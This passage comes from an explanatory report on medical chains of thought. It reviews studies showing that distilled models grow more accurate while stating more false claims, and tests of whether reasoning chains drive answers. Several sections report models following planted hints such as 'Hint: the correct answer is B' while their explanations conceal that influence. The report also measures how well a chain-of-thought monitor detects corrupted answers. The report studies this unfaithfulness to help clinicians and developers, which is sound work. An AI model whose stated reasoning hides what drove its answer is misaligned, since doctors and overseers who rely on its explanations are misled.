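All these checks concern the training data, but in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues checked what a model wrote before and after training. They used MedQA, which has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote two rationales for each of 10,178 training questions, or 20,356 in total. At first it worked without the answer key, and they kept only rationales that reached the right option. If it failed five times, they showed it the right option and asked it to reason towards that, which produced 870 of the rationales (4.3%). They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the full set.

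Another model, Kimi-K2.6, graded one chain of thought for each of 1,273 test questions. It received one step at a time, along with the question, the options and the right answer, and labelled the step correct, wrong or uncertain. Its instructions were to ignore tone and judge only the medical content. A step counts as wrong if it contains any false claim.

Majority-vote accuracy over 64 sampled answers rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. But the share of steps that Kimi flagged as wrong, excluding uncertain ones, rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, compared with 17.3% for the teacher's chains on the same questions. The student's chains also became shorter, going from an average of 5.6 correct and 2.4 wrong steps to about 3.2 of each, by Kimi's labels.

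In one example, the model chose the right option both before and after training. Its reasoning about another option was correct before training, but afterwards the model treated an impaired ability to dilute urine as an impaired ability to concentrate it, which is the opposite problem.

Two clinical experts also labelled 450 steps each without knowing which model had written them. The first expert's labels put the student's error rate at 22.8% before distillation and 35.8% after it, and the teacher's at 4.4%. The second expert's labels put these rates at 23.7%, 36.6% and 8.3%. The experts classed most of the distilled student's errors as medically false or clinically critical (48 of 53 for the first expert and 54 of 56 for the second).

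A model can get better at choosing answers while its statements get worse, because a small shift in votes can change the winner on a four-option question. Before distillation, the right option came second in the vote on 196 questions, and distillation moved it into first place on 123 of them. The average share of right answers among the 64 samples rose from 71.4% to 76.2%, about half as much as majority-vote accuracy did. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing slightly better among answers the model was already giving, which it can do even if some of its statements about the other three options are false.

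Keeping only chains with right answers doesn't solve the problem. On the 784 questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training, the error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers who train a model on another model's chains, selected by checking their answers, would pass on many of these errors.

Jiang and colleagues also retrained the student without the 870 answer-conditioned rationales. On the first 500 test questions, the increase in wrong steps, averaged by question, fell from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points. About 4% of the rationales therefore seem to account for a quarter of the increase. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that rationales written towards a known answer make worse training data. However, these 870 also came from the questions the teacher found hardest, so difficulty may be part of the cause. Most of the increase remained even though the teacher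 had written all the other rationales without seeing the answer. Each student had only one training run, so the exact figures could change with another random seed.

### Which students get worse

The same teacher's rationales had different effects on different students. These figures come from one chain per question on 500 MedQA questions:

| Student | Right answers, before and after | Wrong steps, before and after |
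|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The larger Qwen models declined less, and Mistral-7B seems to have improved. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how much the student model already knows. Checking a multiple-choice answer verifies very little of a long medical rationale. A capable student can learn to imitate how the teacher rules out one disease after another without the knowledge to get each exclusion right. Mistral started out so weak that the rationales supplied medical competence it lacked.

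*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar improvement from a low starting point. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, on medical rationales raised the share of its reasoning steps that agreed with medical textbooks from 49.7% to 63.4%. But more of the steps contributed little, and the score for how much the average step helped predict the right answer fell from 0.39 to 0.22.

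The Mistral result is less certain than it looks because Kimi's ratings were undecided for 14.9% of the trained model's steps, compared with 0.1% before training. If all the undecided steps count as wrong, Mistral's error rate is about 57% both before and after training.

Results outside medicine only partly support the explanation. On grade-school science questions, where rationales are short and closely tied to the answer, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and the share of wrong steps barely changed. On school mathematics, accuracy was flat while the share of wrong steps rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. That is a proportional increase as large as the one on MedQA, even though a mathematical answer constrains its steps much more tightly than a diagnosis does. Jiang and colleagues treat mathematics as a separate case because the teacher's steps there (8.8% wrong) were worse than the untrained student's.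 But the trained student's steps were worse than the teacher's too, so a loose link between answer and rationale may not fully explain the increase in wrong steps.

### How far to trust the judge

Ren and colleagues warn that results can vary with the model used as judge, and they did here. Kimi flagged 50.3% of the distilled student's steps, Hunyuan-A13B flagged 26.0% and GLM-4-32B flagged 17.3%. All three flagged more errors after distillation than before. But the two smaller judges add little to Kimi's evidence, because they left more than half of the steps unlabeled, and counting those steps as correct shrinks their increases to 0.25 and 1.6 points.

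Style might have influenced Kimi, since the untrained model tended to write numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smoother prose. When Jiang and colleagues had the two styles swapped, the gap was still 18.6 points. It was 14.2 points when they hid the right answer from Kimi.

Hiding the answer weakened one of their more specific findings. With the answer visible, the share of wrong steps rose most sharply among those that propose or weigh a possible diagnosis, from 31.1% to 61.8%. With the answer hidden, it rose from 33.2% to 43.3%, and the difference averaged by question was not statistically significant. Kimi may have been marking some reasonable hypotheses as false because they turned out not to be the answer.

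The two experts' labels are the best check on the size of the effect. The experts agreed on 81.6% of steps, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, but both found an increase of about 13 points. A cautious estimate is therefore that distillation raised the share of steps with a false claim from about 23% to about 36%, rather than from 31% to 50%.

### Training on reasons that clinicians wrote

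The hospital's rationales come from specialists rather than a teacher model, which might make a difference. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most favourable evidence. It collects 14,489 cases from published reports in which doctors explain why they accepted one diagnosis and ruled out others. Language models extracted the cases and the reasons. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged 93% of the reasoning to be faithful to the report and clinically relevant.

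They fine-tuned three models on these reasons and measured recall, the share of the doctors' reasons that also appear in the model's chain. Recall rose from 32.4% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 45.1% to 48.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the three models, the average relative gain was 29% in recall and 41% in the chance of a correct diagnosis within ten attempts. (The paper's abstract has these two figures the wrong way round.)

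Training on clinicians' reasons therefore makes a model's reasoning chains more like theirs. However, recall does not penalise false statements. A chain that contains all the clinicians' reasons and five invented ones scores 100%, so recall could not have detected the decline on MedQA. The scoring also favours accurate models, because whenever at least one of a model's ten attempts was correct, the researchers scored a chain from a correct attempt, which is more likely to mention the right reasons.

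MedReason-8B, which descends from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was trained on the MedReason dataset, also gave better answers than Llama but no better reasons. It got the diagnosis right on 24.8% of first attempts, compared with Llama's 16.1%, but recalled 40.7% of the doctors' reasons, compared with Llama's 45.1%.

Other developers have looked for better supervision than a model's own rationales. *S-Chain* (2025) reports that medical imaging models became more accurate with expert-annotated rationales than with rationales from GPT-4.1. *OpenMedReason* (2026) draws its rationales from scientific text by human authors, because model-written ones carry over the habits of the model that wrote them. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps for meeting criteria that clinicians designed, such as how well the model appraises evidence. Scores on those criteria, which the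 training rewards directly, rose by 15.5% on average.

### Highlights in cancer reports

Experts can also supply reasons by marking passages. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied 99,125 such highlights in a collection of 128,649 pathology reports from three US cancer registries. The task was to identify where in the body a cancer had started, from 69 possible sites. A typical highlight was about 14 words long and covered 4% of its report.

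They trained two text classifiers, one standard and one with an extra attention layer, which gives each word or phrase a weight. They used each highlight as a separate training example with the same label as its report. As a control, they trained the classifiers on the same number of additional reports instead of highlights. The table shows accuracy on 22,012 test reports.

| Training data | Standard classifier | With extra attention layer |
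|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| The same reports plus 96,679 highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| The same reports plus 96,679 other reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Reports with the highlights deleted | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Highlights alone | 80.1% | 78.0% |

The highlights helped a little, but additional reports helped more. The comparison may somewhat understate the value of the highlights. Specialists had marked passages only when they disagreed with an automatic coding program, so the original training reports were unusual. The test reports came mostly from the general collection, and the additional reports probably did too.

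Deleting the passages that specialists considered decisive barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. Metzner and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely on a broad range of information in a report, possibly including accidental patterns in the data. A report may also mention the cancer's origin several times, so that deleting one mention removes little information.

The measure of explainability was how many of the highlighted words in 2,446 test reports were also among the words with the highest attention weights. This overlap was greatest after training on reports and highlights together. Training on additional reports gave a similar overlap for weights on single words and a smaller one for weights on phrases. Training on highlights alone gave the lowest overlap.

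The overlap measures plausibility, or how well an explanation matches what a specialist finds convincing. Suppose a classifier identifies breast cancer from the clinic's name in the report, but also gives a high weight to the phrase "carcinoma of the left breast". Its overlap with the specialist's highlight would be high, even if deleting that phrase left the answer unchanged. An explanation that correctly pointed to the clinic's name would score zero. Attention weights are also a disputed guide to what a model relies on, as Metzner and colleagues acknowledge. Training on highlights may therefore make a classifier's explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

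### What an audit of the rationales would have missed

An auditor could have read all 20,356 of DeepSeek's rationales before the training on MedQA. If the rationales resembled DeepSeek's chains on the test questions, the experts' labels suggest that 4% to 8% of the steps would have contained an error. The auditor could have corrected these errors and, with access to the prompts, removed the 870 answer-conditioned rationales. Yet when Jiang and colleagues left out those 870, Kimi still flagged 46.1% of the student's steps on the first 500 test questions, up from 31.0% before training. A student can make a false claim about a new case even if that claim appears nowhere in its training data.

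An auditor who compared the accuracy of two teachers' rationales could also have been misled about which student would reason more accurately. Jiang and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on rationales from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B. Kimi flagged 31.5% of Qwen3-14B's own steps on MedQA questions, nearly twice DeepSeek's rate. But it flagged only 41.1% of the steps from Qwen3-14B's student, compared with 50.3% for DeepSeek's student. GLM-4-32B found a smaller difference in the same direction and Hunyuan-A13B found almost none, so the ranking of the students is uncertain. DeepSeek's more accurate rationales still produced a student with better answers (84.1% correct by majority vote, compared with 78.8%), but not more accurate reasoning.

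The student's wording would not have alerted its users to the rise in errors either. Steps with words such as "might" or "probably" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps, both before and after training. But the student hedged about as much after training as before. The experts found the increase in errors by labelling 150 steps from the untrained student and 150 from the distilled one.

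## Whether medical chains of thought drive the diagnosis

If a third of the steps in a medical chain of thought contain a false claim, those steps can mislead a doctor who reads them. They can also change the diagnosis if the model uses them to reach it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied the tests described earlier to medical questions, editing the chains or planting hints.

### From acute to chronic

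In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They made 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the chain of thought and 13 to the question.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and it correctly chose acetazolamide. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", which makes it a different disease, the model's chain of thought was still about acute mountain sickness, and its answer was still acetazolamide. That answer isn't necessarily wrong, because doctors sometimes use acetazolamide for the chronic disease too.

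To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues used edits that reverse a severity, negate a finding ("reports" becomes "does not report") or change the patient's age or sex. After each edit they checked whether the new chain mentioned the new information and whether the answer changed. Their chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits after which neither happened:

$$\text{CDR} = \Pr(\text{chain does not mention the edit and } \hat{y}' = \hat{y}),$$

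where $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ are the answers before and after the edit. Over 10,615 edits and the 11 models whose chains they could read, the rate was 72.9%. The chain mentioned the new information only 10.5% of the time.

Word matching does not explain the high rate. The program that searched for the new word rarely missed a mention, although it often counted irrelevant ones. When a language model judged by meaning instead, the rate was 74.3%.

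### What an unchanged answer shows

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. Xu and colleagues report that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, but this figure includes questions that a clinician called ambiguous. Both clinicians said the right answer was unchanged for 60.4% of the questions, and they never both said it had changed. On most of these questions, then, a model that reads carefully should keep its answer, so an unchanged answer is not evidence that the model ignored the edit.

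The chain-decoupling rate therefore also depends on the chain. But a chain that doesn't mention an edit is hard to interpret too. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf were 75 instead of 58. A sensible doctor might still diagnose an embolism from the calf, the pulse and the flight, and write nothing about her age. A model that did the same would count as decoupled. If the edit made her 5 years old, which the rules also allow, a doctor would comment on it. The reported frequencies of each kind of edit imply that more than half of the 10,615 changed only age or sex, so cases like the 75-year-old could make up a good part of the 72.9%.

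Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a chain may take new evidence into account without restating it, so they add two tests that don't depend on what the chain mentions. In one they corrupt the chain, and in the other they ask for an answer without a chain.

### Corrupted chains and direct answers

In the first of these tests, the researchers cut the chain in half, deleted a step, changed a number, swapped two steps or inserted a neutral sentence. Each model then continued from the altered chain. Averaged over these edits, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the 14 models, and the median change was about zero.

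Most of these edits give a model little basis for changing its answer. The inserted sentences include a reminder that "the order of operations applies here", which is irrelevant to a diagnosis. The number edits can apply to any number in the chain, so they can change "Step 2" to "Step 4" without altering the medical content. When steps are cut, the model continues writing from that point and can replace them before it answers.

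Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether a chain affects answers, because gains and losses can cancel out. According to the paper's appendix, cutting the chain changed 17% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, compared with 1% when the researchers inserted a neutral sentence. For Mistral-7B the figures were 30% and 15%, even though its average accuracy rose slightly under the edits. So some answers depended on the part of the chain the researchers cut.

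The second test compared nine open models' answers with and without a chain. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, so most of these models didn't need a chain to do well on these questions. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower with a chain, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. Unless something else in the prompts caused these drops, writing a chain changed at least a tenth of each model's answers, mostly for the worse.

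Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not causally drive the final answer. They distinguish this from misdescribing the cause of an answer, and their tests do not establish that chains do the latter. Their results are good evidence that chains rarely improved accuracy on these questions and often did not mention changes to the questions, but much weaker evidence that the chains had no influence on the answers.

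The multiple-choice format may add to the effect, because a model can recognise the right option without working through the case. The open models are also small (at most 14 billion parameters) and fairly old (most date from 2023 or 2024). The study includes three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), but the researchers did not store these models' chains of thought, so they could not calculate decoupling rates for them.

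### Medical training and reasoning training

Two of the models learned from long written reasoning. HuatuoGPT-o1 trained on medical reasoning, and the other is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, trained on that model's general reasoning. Both belong to the Llama family and have 8 billion parameters. Their decoupling rates were 0.80 and 0.51, which seems to favour DeepSeek. The full breakdown, in percentages of edits, gives a different impression:

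| Model | Edit mentioned, answer kept | Edit mentioned, answer changed | Not mentioned, answer kept (decoupled) | Not mentioned, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 3.7 | 71.9 | 11.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 3.6 | 0.7 | 79.5 | 16.2 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 5.9 | 7.5 | 50.9 | 35.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 13.5 | 8.4 | 25.6 | 52.5 |
| All 11 models | 7.6 | 2.9 | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The distilled DeepSeek model's chains mentioned the edit in 13.4% of cases, slightly less often than Llama's (16.5%). Its decoupling rate was lower than Llama's mainly because its answer often changed without any mention of the edit, which is no better for someone who wants the chain to explain the answer. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest decoupling rate, but it answered only 24% of the original questions correctly. A model can get a low decoupling rate just by giving unstable answers.

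HuatuoGPT-o1's high rate is also uncertain. When the language model judged the chains by meaning, HuatuoGPT-o1's rate fell to 70.9% and Llama's rose to 77.7%, which reversed their order. So the study doesn't establish that training on medical reasoning made chains more or less relevant to the answer.

An earlier study, *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), compared models before and after instruction tuning. It measured how much each clinical concept in a question affected the answer and how important the explanation made that concept seem. After tuning, the correlation between these measures rose from 0.08 to 0.22 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.02 to 0.29 for an 8-billion-parameter one. However, the test used only 20 questions and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the improvement could be due to chance.

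The hospital would need a comparison of the same model fine-tuned with and without medical rationales, and neither study made one. The distillation experiment described earlier comes closer, and in it rationales made a medical model somewhat less likely to have its answer before it wrote its chain of thought.

### Edits that argue for another answer

A stronger test of whether a model uses its chain of thought is to change the chain so that it supports a different answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images. For each yes-or-no question, they used another model to change one clinical detail in the original reasoning, such as whether an abnormality was present, so that it implied the opposite answer.

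They then gave the model the edited text in two ways. In the first, they put the text after the question under the heading "Evidence", where the model might follow it simply because it was supplied. In the second, they put the text where the model's own reasoning normally goes, and the model only had to complete the answer.

| Edited text | LLaVA-Med followed it | MedGemma followed it |
|---|---|---|
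| Supplied as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers when the reworded version was presented as the model's own reasoning. The models were therefore responding to the clinical change and not just to different wording.

Describing the text as the model's own had a very different effect from placing it there. LLaVA-Med adopted the text only 16.0% of the time when the heading changed from "Evidence" to "Your own earlier finding" and the prompt no longer told the model to rely on the text. MedGemma treated the two headings almost alike, but it followed a note slightly more often when the heading attributed the note to a senior radiologist instead of a medical student.

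These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, but the two studies tested the models differently. Bhowal and colleagues made changes that should reverse the answer and gave the model no chance to correct the text before answering. Xu and colleagues mostly deleted or rearranged text and let the model continue.

The chains were also very short, averaging about 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. One LLaVA-Med chain consists only of the statement that the heart appears enlarged. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged, editing that statement amounts to editing the answer, which the model only has to repeat. Both models followed edits about whether a finding was present more often than edits about which side of the body it was on. LLaVA-Med followed only 17% of the edits about side, so a chain that names the left lung may not control the model's answer about that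 lung.

Even if a model often follows edited text, its original chain may not have produced its original answer. As in Cox and colleagues' experiments, the model might be able to answer from the image alone and still follow a misleading chain when given one.

### Removing the evidence a model cites

Another test edits the question instead of the chain, removing evidence that the chain cites. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote up to five reasoning steps and supported each with a quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked the question again. This removes part of the patient's case, although they describe it as removing a reasoning step.

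Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer, possibly because the removed information also appeared elsewhere. In one example, about a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still included the baby's several hospital stays with bacterial infections. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere.

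Afolabi and colleagues' figures show that the removals did more harm than good, although they conclude that the removals helped more often than they harmed. Their conclusion would be surprising if the models needed the evidence. For ChatGPT-5, removals turned 5% of right answers wrong and 31% of wrong answers right. But it had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so on average a removal spoiled about $0.05 \times 92 = 4.6$ answers and repaired about $0.31 \times 8 = 2.5$. That matches the fall in its accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation shows more harm than help for the other two models.

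*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six models on 150 licensing-exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed those concepts from the question one at a time. The answer changed for 23.3% of the concepts. It changed more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that right answers often come from shortcuts.

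A simpler explanation is that several findings usually support a right answer, so removing one doesn't change it, while an uncertain model changes its answer easily. Some changes may also be random, since in a separate test the six models gave their most common answer in only 73% to 96% of repeated runs of the same question. In one worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" from a newborn's case changed the answer. But the published case summary does not mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed, and the edit may not have caused the change.

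### Misleading sentences in the record

A patient's record may contain a mistaken diagnosis that staff have copied from one note to the next. Planted hints can show how a model handles such an error.

Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. When the hint was wrong, the three commercial models chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but chose the wrong option equally often whether or not it did. The explanations were two to four sentences long, and the researchers searched them for set phrases, so they may have missed subtler mentions.

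They also tried to mislead the models with the answer's position, giving three worked examples in which the correct option was always B. This had almost no effect. When another option was correct, no model chose B more than 2% of the time. The explanations never mentioned position, which was accurate because position hadn't influenced the answers. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the options cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 39%. That was a different test on an older model, but the drop is large enough that a scoring error is worth ruling out.

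Chest X-ray models have similar problems. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in the text and the images and scored the explanations of six models. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4% on whether their explanations attributed the answer to what had influenced it, although some open models answered just as accurately. Cues in the text changed explanations more than cues in the image. An explanation could also acknowledge a cue without being based on what the X-ray showed. Four radiologists agreed with the automatic scores fairly well on attribution, but hardly at all on whether an explanation sounded appropriately confident.

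*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) is the most detailed study of misleading text, and covers newer models and 8,627 questions. The researchers added to each question either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option is correct. The assertion was more persuasive, even though it contained no medical evidence. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% of the time after the false claim. Attributing the assertion to the patient almost eliminated its effect on GPT-5.4.

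Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the models' reasoning with their replies on a subset of 1,153 questions. Depending on the model and the kind of misleading sentence, 81% to 98% of the chains of thought mentioned the sentence, compared with 7% to 90% of the replies. When that sentence was a bare assertion, GPT-5.4 left it out of 87% of its replies, and in 61% of those cases the model had adopted the wrong answer.

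A further experiment shows how a hidden influence can reach the answer through the chain. The researchers took 40 chains in which a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They copied the beginning of each chain into a version of the question without that sentence, so only the copied text could carry its influence. They then let the model finish, and repeated this with longer and longer beginnings. When the misleading sentence was a false clinical claim, the wrong answer typically became as likely as not about a third of the way through the chain, compared with about 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

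These chains helped produce the wrong answer but contained no mention of what had prompted them. However, any chain will point more strongly towards its conclusion as it nears the end, so some of the late rise may be ordinary. Linzmayer and Elhadad did not check this by running the same test on chains from clean questions.

### What a clinician can use a chain for

A chain of thought is still useful as a list of things to check. Sim and Chen hope that stated reasoning will help clinicians resolve disagreements with a model, and it can do this even if it did not produce the diagnosis. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the model's chain mentions a swollen calf, the doctor can examine the calf. The result is evidence about the patient, whether or not the calf affected the model's diagnosis. The doctor does need to check, because distilled models in particular can produce fluent but false medical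 claims.

A chain of thought can also reveal that misleading text has corrupted an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a small language model as a monitor to detect such answers. With guidance on what to look for and access to an open model's full chain, the monitor caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. It caught at most 32% from the replies alone. Developers of the leading commercial models withhold the full chain, so a hospital that uses one would usually have only the replies to monitor.

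Even with the full chain of thought, many alarms would be false. Suppose misleading text has corrupted 10 of 1,000 diagnoses. The monitor would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 50 sound ones. Reviewing all 58 may be worthwhile, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a diagnosis outright.

Bolla and colleagues advise treating explanations as hypotheses about a model's reasoning. A hospital can test one by deleting the cited finding from the patient's history, as with the D-dimer request. It should first run the model several times on the unaltered history to see how much the diagnosis varies by chance. It should also remove related findings together, since a record may repeat the same evidence. This may be harder with a real record than with an exam question. Jiang and colleagues found no faithfulness tests of free-text reasoning about records that follow a patient over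 time.

How convincing an answer sounds is a poor guide to its quality. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten lay readers to rate short replies by ChatGPT and two other models to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies as clearly more accurate and complete than the others, while the lay readers rated all three models' replies favourably. The ChatGPT replies that physicians considered more accurate tended to be harder for lay readers to understand. Patients are probably no better able to judge a chain of thought, though the study covered only replies.

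EU and US rules treat training data and explanations of outputs separately. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers some uses, including emergency triage, but not diagnostic software in general. In the US, a federal rule published in 2024 requires developers of certified health-record software to tell users about the data behind the predictive tools the developers supply, though the health department proposed dropping this requirement in December 2025. US law has no general requirement to give reasons for a model's output, but decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the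 basis for its recommendations. None of these provisions requires a developer to show that a chain of thought describes how the model reached its answer. The EU timetable for high-risk systems was also under revision at the end of 2025, so a hospital would need to check the current texts before relying on either set of rules.
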